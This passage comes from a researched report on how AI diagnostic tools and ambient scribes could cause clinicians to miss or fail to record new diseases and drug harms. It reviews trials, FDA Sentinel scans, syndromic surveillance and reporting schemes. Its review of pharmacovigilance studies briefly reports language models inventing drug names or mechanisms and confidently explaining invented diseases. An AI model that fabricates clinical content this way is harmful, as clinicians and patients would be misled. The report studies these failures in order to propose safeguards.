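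This is good evidence that the physicians were not simply copying the chatbot. It is weaker evidence about AI scribes, which draft the note themselves. The comparison would also be unlikely to detect the loss of one strange symptom from one note in a thousand, and such a loss could be enough to hide a new disease.

### Which diagnoses doctors consider

AI can help doctors think of diagnoses they would have missed. The Spanish doctors could submit up to three diagnoses for each patient. After adjustment, the right one was among them in 62% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. Their first choice was right in 48% without AI and 57% with it, but this improvement was less certain. The doctors working without AI had no books or internet access, so the benefit in an ordinary clinic would probably be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

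Help in ruling out rare diseases would be especially useful for discovery. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026) tested 42 orthopaedic physicians on 40 cases, first without a language model's help and then with it. The physicians could not consult reference works, and they diagnosed the same cases twice on the same day, so any benefit may have come partly from a second look.

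Access to a good model doesn't guarantee that doctors will use its suggestions. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to Sánchez, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One possible explanation is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. This habit could keep a doctor from abandoning a discovery if the first impression is that the case is odd, but a doctor who first suspects a familiar disease may ignore model output showing what doesn't fit.

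Doctors may also be more sceptical of AI when a patient's problem is unclear, and these are the patients who matter most here. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 clinicians at one American health system. 75% said they would trust AI for stable patients, but only 44% said they would for emergency patients whose problem was still unclear. The questions were hypothetical, and the Pakistani trial suggests that people who know AI makes errors can still follow its wrong advice.

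A tool's suggestions also depend on what people enter. *A Perspective from a Case Conference on Comparing the Diagnostic Process* (Harada, Shimizu and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in Japan between an expert diagnostician and Isabel, a program that lists possible diagnoses. The patient was a 71-year-old man who could drink but not eat solid food. The 80 doctors in the audience chose four keywords, including "dysphagia", or difficulty swallowing. Isabel's main suggestions did not include the right diagnosis, a failure of the pituitary gland, but it did suggest hormonal disorders when "dysphagia" was left out. The expert noticed that the man was taking only nine breaths a minute, which no one had entered into Isabel, and used this to work towards the answer.

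This was one case with an old program, and a modern language model could have processed the whole file. But a doctor who types a two-line question into a chatbot still chooses which findings to include, and the ones that seem irrelevant are the easiest to leave out.

None of these studies measured how many different diagnoses a group of doctors considers. That number could fall even if every doctor's list got longer. Suppose ten unaided doctors each think of three diagnoses for the same puzzling patient and come up with 12 different ones between them. If AI gives each doctor the same list of five, and they add nothing to it, each doctor considers two more diagnoses than before but the group considers seven fewer. The lost diagnoses may include an unusual one that only one doctor would have thought of.

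### From known diseases to new ones

Wrong AI advice about a new disease could mislead doctors more than wrong advice about breast cancer. The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting the false suggestions, and no doctor has experience of a disease that has just appeared. But researchers try to make their planted errors plausible, whereas a familiar diagnosis may fit a new disease so badly that doctors object to it. It is unclear which difference matters more.

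How researchers score answers is also a problem, because a doctor can diagnose a patient correctly and still miss the anomaly, as could have happened with the first AIDS patients. A study that counts correct diagnoses could therefore find that AI improves accuracy but overlook that doctors have stopped asking why a healthy young man has an unusual infection.

A direct test could adapt Cusacovich and colleagues' simulated clinic. Specialists would invent a disease or drug reaction with a consistent set of symptoms that partly resembled those of a familiar condition. Inventing one avoids a problem with using real diseases from the past, which the doctors or the model might have read about. Each doctor would see 20 simulated patients, two with the invented condition and the rest with known conditions, some of them rare. The researchers would tell the doctors that the study was about ordinary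 consultations and reveal its purpose afterwards, because doctors who expect an anomaly will look for one.

Doctors would be randomly assigned to one of four groups: diagnostic AI, an ambient scribe, both or neither. All could use their normal reference works. This would separate the effect on noticing from the effect on recording. The researchers would measure:

- whether the doctor said that something about the patient did not fit;
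- whether the note kept the details needed to recognise the disease;
- whether the doctor sent a report;
- how often doctors raised the alarm about patients with known conditions;
- whether doctors who used the same tool overlooked the same patients.

Reviewers who did not know which tools the doctors had used could then read the notes and try to work out which patients belonged together.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose that unaided doctors notice the anomaly in 10% of consultations and AI halves this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need about 870 consultations involving the invented disease, half of them with diagnostic AI. At two per doctor, that means about 435 doctors, or somewhat more because the same doctor's two results are likely to be similar. If unaided doctors noticed the disease 40% of the time, about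 82 doctors would be enough to detect a halving. But AI might do less harm with such a conspicuous disease, so finding no harm there would not rule out harm with obscure ones.

Doctors may also be more careful in a simulation than at the end of a long clinic. A field trial could introduce the same tools at different hospitals in random order and track what staff record and report. A hospital might go for decades without seeing a new disease, so the researchers would probably have to count reports of drug reactions not yet on the drug's label.

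## Trials of automated detection of unusual cases and drug harms

Software can search medical records for unusual patients whether or not a doctor has remarked on them, so it might make up for clinicians who notice less. Janoudi and colleagues go further. They consider it inefficient to wait for a busy doctor to publish an odd case, and predict that a systematic search would lead to more discoveries. Health agencies have already tried automated searches for drug harms and outbreaks, but the results have been more modest than this prediction.

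### Looking for patients the model got wrong

Janoudi and colleagues propose five steps:

1. Choose a group of patients and an outcome, such as pregnant women and premature birth.
2. Train a model to predict the outcome from the patients' records.
3. Pick out the patients about whom the model was confidently wrong, such as a woman with a predicted risk of 2% who gave birth at 28 weeks.
4. Ask a panel of experts to find out why.
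5. Turn any case they cannot explain into a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

Flagging patients whose diagnosis a model had rated as unlikely could catch cases that a detector of unfamiliar diseases would miss. The first AIDS patients had a known type of pneumonia, but a model that predicted the risk of it from age and medical history would have put the risk near zero for a previously healthy 31-year-old man. Janoudi and colleagues call such a patient a contextual outlier, meaning someone whose condition is unusual only given their circumstances. They also expect a more accurate model to flag fewer patients, and a larger share of those patients to have something new.

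The search could fail if the model learns the new pattern before anyone looks at the outliers. If the training records included 50 babies with limb defects whose mothers' notes mentioned thalidomide, a good model would treat thalidomide as a risk factor, predict the defects correctly and flag none of those babies. Researchers could avoid this by training the model on older records, or by checking which factors it relies on. Janoudi and colleagues, however, mostly have in mind cases where the records don't contain the cause, so they want the panel to look for information elsewhere, as the Boston doctors did when they talked to their patients' mothers about diethylstilbestrol.

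They searched for studies that used outlier analysis in obstetrics, a field they chose because drug research often leaves out pregnant women. The search, in September 2021, returned 5,673 records, but only two studies qualified. One compared the antenatal visits of 905 women with Italian guidelines, and the other looked for American counties whose teenage birth rates differed from their neighbours'. Neither was designed to discover anything about disease, so the claim that outlier analysis would find more than clinicians do was still an untested prediction, at least in obstetrics.

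### Scanning 83,000 outcomes

Automated searches for drug harms have advanced much further than those for unusual cases. A 2007 law required the FDA to monitor medicines actively instead of only waiting for reports, and the agency set up the Sentinel System. It relies mainly on insurance claims, the bills that doctors, hospitals and pharmacies send to insurers. According to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), new data were being collected on 128.7 million people in April 2024. Each insurer keeps its own data, runs the FDA's program on them and sends back only the totals.

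Most Sentinel studies test an existing suspicion. Since 2022 the FDA has also used a program called TreeScan to look for unsuspected harms. TreeScan arranges diagnoses in a tree, with broad groups dividing into narrower ones, and checks at each branch whether people on the drug have more new diagnoses than expected. If doctors record the same harm under several related codes, the excess may still show up where those branches join.

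*Signal Identification Studies in Sentinel* (Maro, 2024) describes scans of about 83,000 outcomes per drug. Testing each outcome at the usual 5% level would produce roughly 4,000 false alarms, so the scanning method, TreeScan, uses a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of comparisons. Researchers estimate what to expect without the drug from either similar patients on another medicine or the same patients at a different time. Comparing patients with themselves removes the effect of lasting differences between people, but it cannot detect a risk that rises and then stays high.

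The scan of semaglutide, sold as Ozempic, found more nausea, vomiting and constipation, all known side effects, among its users than among matched users of another diabetes drug. It also raised alerts for obesity and sleep apnoea, probably because doctors were prescribing semaglutide for weight loss. Among people taking the migraine drug erenumab, the alerts included COVID-19, most likely because of an outbreak, and a group of disorders of the brain's blood vessels. Reviewers examined those patients' histories and thought the drug was an unlikely cause.

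The most striking alert concerned risankizumab, a drug for psoriasis and some other inflammatory diseases. The software found that gallstones were diagnosed about 15 times as often as expected 9 to 11 days after treatment began. People had to work out that this was a false alarm. The patients had gone into hospital with something more serious, and scans there had happened to show gallstones.

By the time of the assessment, the FDA had formally investigated alerts from two scans and closed both investigations at the first stage. The scans had picked up known side effects, which suggests that the method works, but they had not led to the discovery of a new harm. The assessment names only eight products that the FDA had scanned, and these may have had no unknown harms to find.

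The scans also come too late for some harms and don't cover others. For the first trials of the method, the FDA wanted drugs with at least 25,000 new users. A harm that affects 1 in 10,000 would produce two or three cases among them, and by then doctors would already have had time to report some. Those trials also excluded cancers and outcomes of pregnancy, so they would have missed the harms of thalidomide and diethylstilbestrol. Sentinel now links 11.8 million deliveries to the mothers' records, and its programmers have added tools for scanning infants' diagnoses.

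Maro's comparison of spontaneous reports and claims fits the case histories. Spontaneous reports arrive sooner and are better for detecting rare, serious events that look obviously drug-induced, while claims are better for detecting harms that develop slowly or resemble common illnesses, such as the heart attacks that rofecoxib caused.

### Questions that claims cannot answer

Before the FDA orders a company to study a suspected risk, it must decide whether Sentinel's main analysis system could study it instead. According to slides from the Sentinel System (2024), the system was inadequate for 197 of 330 safety concerns, or 59.6%, from 2016 to 2021. The 2025 assessment adds 134 more for 2022 to 2024, of which 125 arose before the drug's approval. By the end of 2024, the FDA had judged the system adequate under this rule for only 26 serious risks. The FDA generally documents the reasons for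 a failure only when it orders a company to do a study instead, so there may have been other failures it did not count.

The assessment counts the reasons but excludes most concerns about pregnancy. For 60 concerns, the claims lacked clinical data such as laboratory results. For 43, no set of diagnostic codes could adequately describe what the researchers were looking for. For 25, the necessary details were only in doctors' notes, and for 25, patients needed to remain in the data for longer, mostly because cancers take years to appear. Some concerns had several of these problems. The lack of adequate codes would be most severe for a disease without a name, which has no code at all.

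The Sentinel Operations Center has started to link claims to medical records. The linked collections cover about 25 million people, far fewer than the claims do, so rare harms are harder to find in them.

Sentinel has been most useful when a person already suspected a particular harm. FDA staff read a published case report about a baby who developed dangerously low blood sugar while taking nadolol, a beta-blocker, for a haemangioma (a growth of blood vessels). They used Sentinel to find out how many children were taking beta-blockers and how often their blood sugar fell. The results, together with other reports, led the agency to change the labels of the whole class of drugs. Because staff knew from the case report what to look for, they didn't need a scan to pick out this harm among 83,000 others. Most such checks don't lead to a label change. According to a poster from the Sentinel System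 (2024), the FDA evaluated 170 concerns from 2016 to 2023 and changed labels for 12 of them.

### Language models that read notes, reports and posts

Notes contain much of what claims leave out, and language models can read far more of them than people can. Kim, Oh and Jeong (2026), in *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 83 studies of such models, 26 of them on clinical records. In one study, GPT-4 identified mentions of drug reactions with an F1 score of 0.921 after researchers prompted it to correct its own errors. F1 combines the share of the model's findings that are right with the share of true mentions that it finds, and a perfect score is 1. In another study, smaller open models searched hospital notes for lung clots that developed during patients' stays. They found 87.5% to 100% of the cases and correctly ruled out such clots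 in 94.9% to 98.9% of the other patients.

Even older software did well at identifying drug harms in written records. *Large Language Models for Adverse Drug Events* (2025) describes a program that found 96% of the links between drugs and their harms in 505 discharge summaries, and 93% of the links it reported were correct. Another program translated free-text reports of drug reactions into standard codes almost as accurately as people did.

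These scores are good, but they mostly measure whether software can find what a doctor has written. If a note says that a patient developed a rash from an antibiotic, the doctor has already made the connection. To discover a new harm, software must find patients whose doctors recorded a drug and a symptom without connecting them, and flag the drug as a possible cause. The models are worse at this. Kim and colleagues found that models identified drugs and symptoms more reliably than they judged cause, and that false alarms were the most consistently reported fault. Some models also invented drug names or mechanisms. Most of the studies used old records or benchmarks, and the two reviewers rated the evaluation design as high risk in 70% and 76% of the studies.

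Less clearly described harms may also be harder to find. The Sentinel assessment reports a test of software that searched clinical records for two kinds of event. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored about 0.77 for suicide attempts but only 0.31 for sleep-related behaviours, which are closer to the vague, odd complaint that might be the first sign of a new reaction.

Katz, Dhankar and colleagues (2026), in *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, searched family doctors' records for harms that had led to a change of medicine. Such a change is useful indirect evidence, because a doctor who switches a drug has often suspected it, even if nobody sent a report. It won't help if an AI tool has led the doctor to rule out the drug. Other researchers want to automate part of the review. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language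 models for primary suspect drug identification*, compared language models with experts at identifying the main suspect drug in reports to the FDA. A model that relies on existing labels could wrongly pick an old drug with a known risk over a new one that the patient was also taking.

Patients' online posts don't depend on what a doctor records. The woman with numb patches might describe them on a forum, and name her migraine drug, on the same day that her doctor records carpal tunnel syndrome. Kim and colleagues found ten studies of patients' posts and similar sources, and judged the approach promising but difficult. People use slang and misspell drug names, and a model trained on one platform or vaccine campaign may not work on another.

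The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which brings together regulators, drug companies and academics, released draft guidance on AI in pharmacovigilance in 2025. Its working group wants human oversight to depend on the risk. It also asks users to test that the software is valid and robust, be open about how they use it, protect privacy, check that it treats groups of patients fairly, and make somebody accountable for it. On these principles, a company might let software remove duplicate reports with only occasional checks. Software that decides which reports nobody will read needs much closer supervision, because nobody would be alerted to a signal missed in an unread report.

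### New York's 236 alarms

Searches for outbreaks have a longer record. In November 2001, soon after the anthrax attacks, New York City's health department began collecting daily data from hospital emergency departments. A program sorted patients' complaints into vomiting, diarrhoea, fever, breathing problems and "other", and raised an alarm when visits rose unusually across the city or in one area. Monitoring symptoms in this way, without waiting for diagnoses, is called syndromic surveillance.

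Balter, Weiss and colleagues, in *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City*, reviewed the alarms for vomiting and diarrhoea up to August 2004. Of the 98 citywide alarms, 73 came during the yearly outbreaks of norovirus and rotavirus, two common stomach viruses. The city's health department also believed that a rise in diarrhoea after the blackout of August 2003 was real. It could not link any of the other citywide alarms, or any of the 138 local ones, to an outbreak.

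Some of the local alarms may still have been real, but they were hard to check. Patients had usually gone home before the alarm, and their notes contained little about what they had eaten or whom they had met. After one citywide alarm in February 2004, the department sent clinics 20 kits for collecting samples. Ten children provided samples, many of which were unusable, and it took six weeks to establish that four of the children had norovirus.

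The outbreaks that the system missed are stronger evidence against it. Over the same period, the department investigated 49 outbreaks of stomach illness, each with more than ten patients, and the system detected none of them. In 36, few or none of the patients had gone to an emergency department. In some of the others, the hospital was not part of the system or the patients arrived over several days. Twice, staff recorded a whole group of patients under a label such as "school incident", which the program could not translate into a symptom.

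One outbreak made 150 schoolchildren ill, and 65 of them went to the same emergency department. A doctor there reported it that day. The hospital wasn't in the system, so Balter and colleagues later added its data to see whether the program would have detected the outbreak. The program found six cases of diarrhoea in the school's area, where 0.2 were expected, but that excess ranked only 25th among the 138 local alarms and would probably have been ignored. Counting vomiting and diarrhoea separately had also weakened the signal. Checking more combinations of symptoms and ages would have helped to find this outbreak, but it would also have produced 296 extra alarms a year.

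### Five cases in 100,000 visits

When a disease or drug harm is rare, even an accurate detector can raise far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 5 of 100,000 visits involve a new disease. A detector flags 80% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.5% of the rest (its specificity), which is better than the models that looked for lung clots. It will flag 4 of the 5 patients and about 500 of the other 99,995 visits, so fewer than 1 in 100 flags will be correct. An expert who spent 15 minutes on each of the 504 flags would need 126 hours, more than three working weeks.

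Requiring several similar flags before anyone investigates greatly reduces this work. Suppose the software sorts flags into 1,000 groups, based on 50 patterns of symptoms and 20 districts. If the 500 false flags fall among these groups at random, each group gets an average of 0.5, and few groups get many. The five real patients have the same disease, so suppose they all belong in one group.

| Flags required in a group | Groups that qualify by chance | Chance that flags on the five real patients are enough |
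|---|---|---|
| 1 | 393 | Over 99.9% |
| 2 | 90 | 99% |
| 3 | 14 | 94% |
| 4 | 2 | 74% |

With a threshold of three, experts would review about 15 groups instead of 504 patients and would usually still find the disease. Malone and Tempest recognised the hantavirus outbreak in much the same way.

This approach would work less well on real data. False flags cluster during a flu season, or when a hospital changes its software and a new phrase appears in hundreds of notes. If three of the five patients complained of breathlessness and two of exhaustion, the software could also put them in separate groups, as New York's did with vomiting and diarrhoea. And because it needs a cluster, this approach cannot recognise a new disease from a single remarkable case.

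In *Science Advances* in 2022, Mallory Nobles, Daniel Neill and colleagues described a newer system that forms its own groups of unusual words from the free text of patients' complaints and looks for places where they cluster. It also learns from health officials which clusters are worth their time. In a blinded test, staff of New York's health department judged that it found more events of interest, with fewer false alarms, than an existing method. It is probably better suited to discovery than the 2001 system, because a new disease doesn't have to fit a category chosen in advance. However, the test measured officials' interest in the clusters and did not include a disease new to medicine.

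Other software searches the news. The Canadian company BlueDot warned its clients about the pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, four days after Zhang Jixian reported her patients and a day after the city sent its emergency notice to hospitals. The warning has become a well-known example of AI detecting a pandemic early. BlueDot's software helped to spread the news quickly, but it could not have done so if doctors had recorded the cases as ordinary winter pneumonia and not reported them.

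### What clinicians still have to supply

People had to do much of the work in all of these systems. Reviewers read patients' histories to explain the gallstones, and New York's alarms produced no findings when nobody had taken a sample. More reliable language models could take over some of the reading, but they cannot examine patients who have gone home or ask them questions that the doctor didn't.

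Above all, these methods depend on somebody recording the observation. An insurance claim contains the diagnosis that the clinician settled on, so if an AI tool has led the clinician to a familiar but wrong diagnosis, Sentinel will count that one. TreeScan can still detect the harm if the wrong code is close to the right one in its tree of diagnoses, but not if doctors have recorded a drug's liver damage as an infection. A search of the clinicians' notes could do better if the notes mention the odd symptom.

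The detector in the example had a 94% chance of flagging at least three of the five patients. That chance falls to 32% if doctors or their scribes record the telling symptom for only half of such patients and the software cannot recognise the others. The number of false flags stays the same. Even a detector that flagged every patient whose symptom was in the notes would have only a 50% chance of flagging at least three.

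## Ways to keep unusual cases reported when AI is in use

Software can search only what somebody has recorded, so a clinic that uses AI has to record odd observations when patients mention them and make sure they aren't lost before somebody who sees many cases reads them. Nobody appears to have tested a complete system for this, but researchers have tested some of its parts. The evidence is best for measures that get clinicians to send reports.

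### The doctor's impression first

Before the AI shows its diagnosis, the doctor could type a line or two about what seems to be wrong and what doesn't fit. Even if the doctor then adopts the AI's diagnosis, the first impression stays on file.

Hospitals can keep a record of disagreement between clinicians by storing the diagnoses they make before seeing an AI's answer. Clinicians who see the same answer tend to move towards it, and so towards one another. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye specialists diagnosed 100 cases before and after seeing the response of AMIE, a medical language model from Google. They agreed on the leading diagnosis in 66% of cases beforehand and 77% afterwards. Much of this change was probably improvement, since they also ranked the right diagnosis higher. But a hospital that stored only the final answers would have no record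 that its specialists had first disagreed on at least 11 of the cases, which are likely to include puzzling ones.

Doctors who decide before seeing the AI's advice can still be misled by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, experts abandoned their own correct assessments for wrong AI advice at a rate of 7%. They also relied more on the AI under time pressure.

*From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which some doctors worked out their own answers, pasted them into an AI system along with the case, and then revised or kept them. But models tend to repeat diagnoses they are given, so a better system would store the doctor's impression where the model can't read it until after answering.

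Software that comments only after a clinician has acted may teach the clinician to avoid mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that checks a clinician's entries during a visit and raises a red alert if it finds a serious problem. Over time, clinicians who had the tool made fewer of the common mistakes that set off a first alert. However, this evidence is about common mistakes. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved also seemed to have stopped paying attention to them.

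A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would spend about eight minutes recording impressions, at 20 seconds per patient. Some doctors would type "viral?" for everyone or consult a chatbot on their phone first, and either would defeat the purpose. Requiring an impression only when the doctor asks the AI for a diagnosis would save time.

### What the diagnosis leaves unexplained

The tool should be able to return "unexplained". When it gives a diagnosis, it should also list beneath it any findings the diagnosis doesn't explain. For the first AIDS patient, it might have written "Pneumocystis pneumonia" and, underneath, "no known cause of weak immunity in a man of 31".

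No trial seems to have tested such a list. Models rarely abstain when abstaining is optional, so developers would probably have to make the list a compulsory step. The list would be empty if a model explained everything, as several did with invented signs and diseases. If a model listed every minor ache, false alarms would soon outnumber real anomalies and doctors would learn to skip the list. Showing only findings that are new for the patient would keep it short, and those that began soon after a new medicine could go at the top.

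### The patient's own words

An ambient scribe could keep the patient's own description of the main symptoms, with dates, beside the note it drafts. If the doctor shortened "my hands went numb in patches ten days after the first tablet" to "hand numbness", the record would still contain both versions.

Records already lose this kind of detail without AI. Aung and colleagues cite a study of hospital patients with skin reactions to drugs, where only one in five discharge summaries described the reaction. *Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) compared interviews with medical records for patients with unexplained pneumonia in two Chinese hospitals. In interviews, 62 of 303 patients said they had recently been near poultry, pigs or other animals. None of the 311 records examined noted such contact, and 292 did not mention the subject. About half of the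 records did state whether the patient had touched water that might contain parasites, because Chinese doctors routinely ask about that when taking a personal history.

An AI scribe can record only what is said, so it might also need to prompt the doctor to ask about animals, travel, work and new medicines. Xiang and colleagues recommend adding questions about exposure to the electronic record for this reason. However, each extra question takes time, and fixed questions reflect what people already suspect, so a checklist in 1961 would not have asked about thalidomide, a sedative then considered safe in pregnancy.

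Keeping patients' words also creates a privacy risk, since people mention relatives, affairs and employers. Storing a few relevant sentences is safer than storing the whole recording, but the software that selects them could discard an unusual remark. A clinic could keep full transcripts for a few weeks so the doctor can check them if the patient returns with the same complaint.

### A report that is already half written

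If a patient has recently started a medicine and develops a problem that the diagnosis doesn't explain, the software could open a report with the drug, dates, test results and other medicines already filled in. The doctor would add a sentence and send the report, or decline to send it.

Two American pilot projects tried versions of this long before language models. *Secondary use of electronic health record data* (2010) describes one with 26 clinicians in Boston. When a doctor stopped a patient's medicine, the system showed an alert with a question about side effects, according to Nextgov's *E-Records Capture Drug Reactions* (2010). The clinicians sent 217 reports in about five months and spent an average of 53 seconds on each. Of the 23 who answered a survey, 21 had sent no reports to the FDA in the previous year.

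The FDA then examined the reports. Brajovic, PiazzaHepp and colleagues (2012), in *Quality assessment of spontaneous triggered adverse event reports*, found that most described reactions already on the drug's label. Software had filled in details that were easy to copy, such as age and sex. But reviewers most needed a useful description of the reaction and dates showing that it followed the drug to judge cause, and these were often missing or contradictory. A scribe that keeps the patient's words could supply some of this missing information. The trigger was also poorly suited to discovery, because a doctor who doesn't suspect the drug has no reason to stop it.

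*Advanced Clinical Decision Support for Vaccine Adverse Event Detection and Reporting* (Baker, Kaelber and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that detected possible vaccine reactions without relying on a doctor to suspect them. For six weeks after each vaccination at an Ohio health system, the program checked the patient's records for abnormal test results, new allergies and any new diagnosis that could conceivably be related. When it found one, it sent the clinician a message with a report ready to approve.

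| Result in eight months | Number |
|---|---|
| Vaccinations | 91,622 |
| Messages to clinicians | 1,385 |
| Messages opened | 1,304 |
| Messages answered | 209 |
| Reports that clinicians approved | 16 |
| Reports that the program sent by itself | 16 |

The reporting rate rose from 1.1 to 34.9 per 100,000 vaccinations. The earlier rate is based on only three reports, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The 16 automatic reports were of events that clinicians had already coded as vaccine reactions, but even without them the rate was about 17 per 100,000. The prompts also led to one approved report of fluid around the lungs, which people had rarely reported after vaccination.

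Clinicians ignored most of the messages even though they received fewer than one a month on average, so too many alerts can hardly be the whole explanation. Perhaps they saw no reason to answer when they didn't think the vaccine was responsible. The form should therefore make clear that a suspicion is enough. According to *Vaccine-Associated Enhanced Respiratory Disease*, reports "need not establish causation", and working out the cause is the surveillance system's job.

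### Teaching people to report

The evidence for training is stronger than the evidence for software. *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), a Cochrane systematic review of 15 studies, found that a teaching session combined with a reminder card and a report form roughly tripled the number of reports. Reports increased almost fivefold for unexpected reactions and almost ninefold for reactions to new drugs, the two kinds that matter most here. The last figure comes from two studies, and the true increase could plausibly be anything from about threefold to 22-fold.

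Shalviri and colleagues rate this evidence as low-certainty. They could not tell whether linking to the report form from the electronic record made any difference. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so nobody knows how many of the extra reports wasted reviewers' time.

The form of teaching probably matters. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* pooled randomised trials and found that workshops raised the odds of reporting about sixfold, while the benefit of telephone calls was uncertain. The effect also fades. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, a medical centre that used posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders had far more reports than two others during the campaign, but its reports then gradually declined.

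A reporting app can raise reporting rates above what training alone achieves. *Adverse drug reaction reporting with the Med Safety app in Uganda* (Kiguba, Ndagije and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in 367 health facilities that provided HIV treatment. Staff in both groups learned how to report drug reactions, and one group also learned to do so with a smartphone app. The app group made 10.6 reports per 100,000 person-months, compared with 5.9 in the other group. Because facilities were assigned at random and both groups had training, this trial is the best evidence that an easier form helps by itself. It also suggests a smaller benefit than the two American pilots, which had no control groups.

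### China's channel for unexplained pneumonia

In 2004, after SARS, China began national surveillance for pneumonia of unknown etiology (unknown cause), the kind of case that a diagnostic tool might mislabel. If doctors had found no cause, hospitals had to report any patient with a fever above 38°C, pneumonia on a scan, certain white blood cell results and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics. A clinician told a supervisor, who told a director. The director could take the case to a committee of experts, which decided whether to report it.

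The system helped to detect human infections with several new bird flu viruses. But when Xiang and colleagues placed trained officers in two hospitals in Anhui province for three months in 2016, they found 335 patients who met the definition, 13% of those admitted with acute respiratory infections. Clinicians and their hospitals had reported none of them to the national system.

The main reason was that clinicians didn't know about the system. In 76% of interviews about these cases, the responsible clinician was unaware of it, and in 53% the clinician did not understand the definition. None of the 37 clinicians interviewed at the general hospital had heard of the system. At the other hospital, which specialized in infectious diseases and had treated bird flu, 55% had heard of it. That included everyone with more than ten years' experience, but only 23% of those with less than five. National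 training had stopped in 2008.

One doctor correctly reported a patient with severe lung failure to his supervisor. The case went through the hospital's committee, and the local disease control centre tested a sample, but the case went no further after the sample tested negative for influenza. The reporting system was meant for illnesses of unknown cause, so a negative test was not a good reason to drop the patient, but staff were in effect using the system to look for bird flu.

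Making reporting easier also produced more cases than laboratories and investigators could handle. During the H7N9 bird flu outbreak of 2013, the authorities let clinicians report cases without the committee's approval. Clinicians reported 1,118 cases in five weeks, more than in the previous ten years combined, and the authorities brought back the approval requirement. Xiang and colleagues estimate that clinicians would report hundreds of thousands of cases a year if they fully complied with the definition.

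An "unexplained" button in a diagnostic tool could easily run into the same problems. Few staff will press it if they have never heard of the person who receives the cases, and that person will soon stop looking at them if the button covers one pneumonia patient in eight. The 2016 pilot covered only two hospitals, in areas with no known bird flu cases at the time, but clinicians elsewhere in China also knew little about the system.

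### A reviewer who replies

A hospital could send its unexplained cases to a named person, such as an infectious disease specialist or a pharmacist, who looks for similar cases and writes back. Bruce Tempest did this informally for the doctors who rang him about the hantavirus deaths.

The workload could be manageable if hospitals do the first review themselves. The 335 pneumonia cases amount to fewer than two per hospital per day. If each case took 15 minutes, a reviewer would need about half an hour a day to decide which ones needed further tests. Other kinds of unexplained illness would add to that, so a large hospital might need a full-time reviewer.

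There is little direct evidence that replying to reports increases reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) lists a lack of feedback or visible action among the reasons patients give for not reporting. This probably discourages clinicians too, and a short message such as "two other practices have described this" would give them a reason to report the next case. A reviewer who is on holiday or sceptical could stop a case from going further, so clinicians should be able to report straight to the drug agency or health department, with a copy to the reviewer.

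### Testing with missing diseases

Before a hospital group buys a tool, the group or a regulator could test it on diseases that the developer had no chance to include. The test could mix invented illnesses with known ones, a method that would work equally well in a trial of doctors. The testers would count how often the tool gave an invented illness a familiar name, how often it listed the finding that didn't fit, and how often it raised a false alarm.

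Such a test needs many different illnesses. By the rule of three, a tool that handled 60 cases without an error could still have a true error rate of about 5%. If all 60 patients had the same invented disease, the test would show little about how the tool handles other diseases. The cases must also stay off the internet, because chatbots quickly picked up bixonimania.

Testers should repeat the exercise after every major update, because a new version may give an ordinary explanation for something that the old one flagged. Hospitals could also test their staff and reporting channel by sending a simulated case through the system every few months and checking whether the message arrives and whether anyone answers. At the two Anhui hospitals, one such exercise might have revealed the problem within a week.

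### Changing what the law expects of doctors

None of these measures will last if the law and hospital budgets push doctors out of diagnosis. Froomkin and colleagues considered many remedies for this problem and found faults in all of them.

| Remedy | How it might help | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Treat some patients without AI | Provides an independent comparison | Worse care for those patients, if the AI is better |
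| Use separate AI systems for separate groups of patients | The systems can correct one another | Each learns from fewer patients, so all may be less accurate |
| Train several different systems on all the data | Disagreements reveal errors, as in hurricane forecasting | High costs favour one provider, and companies guard their data |
| Make AI explain itself | Doctors can spot mistakes | Explanations were not yet practical for doctors in 2019 |
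| Tax AI or subsidise doctors | Hospitals keep more doctors | Patients or taxpayers pay |
| Fund a small corps of specialists from a tax on AI | They check the AI and respond to emergencies | Hard to decide its size, recruit and train |
| Excuse doctors who don't use AI | Removes the legal pressure | Patients lose better diagnoses, and the savings still tempt hospitals |
| Excuse doctors who overrule AI, unless grossly negligent | Doctors dare to disagree | They will also overrule more correct diagnoses |

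One proposal is to define the legal standard of care as AI plus meaningful review by a doctor. A hospital that let AI diagnose alone would then fall below the standard, however accurate the AI was. The proposal's supporters admit that this would be expensive, that some patients might no longer be able to afford care, and that courts would have to work out what "meaningful" means. They compare it to the rule that pilots stay in the cockpit even though autopilots can fly the plane.

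The harder objection is that having doctors review AI readings can make them less accurate. Suppose an AI reads 100,000 scans and gets 2,000 wrong. Reviewing doctors correct 10% of those errors, or 200, but also overrule 1% of the 98,000 correct readings, which adds 980 new errors. The total rises from 2,000 to 2,780. To break even, the doctors could overrule no more than about 1 in 500 correct readings. If the *JAMA* article on autonomous AI is right about how doctors affect performance, many reviewers would exceed that rate.

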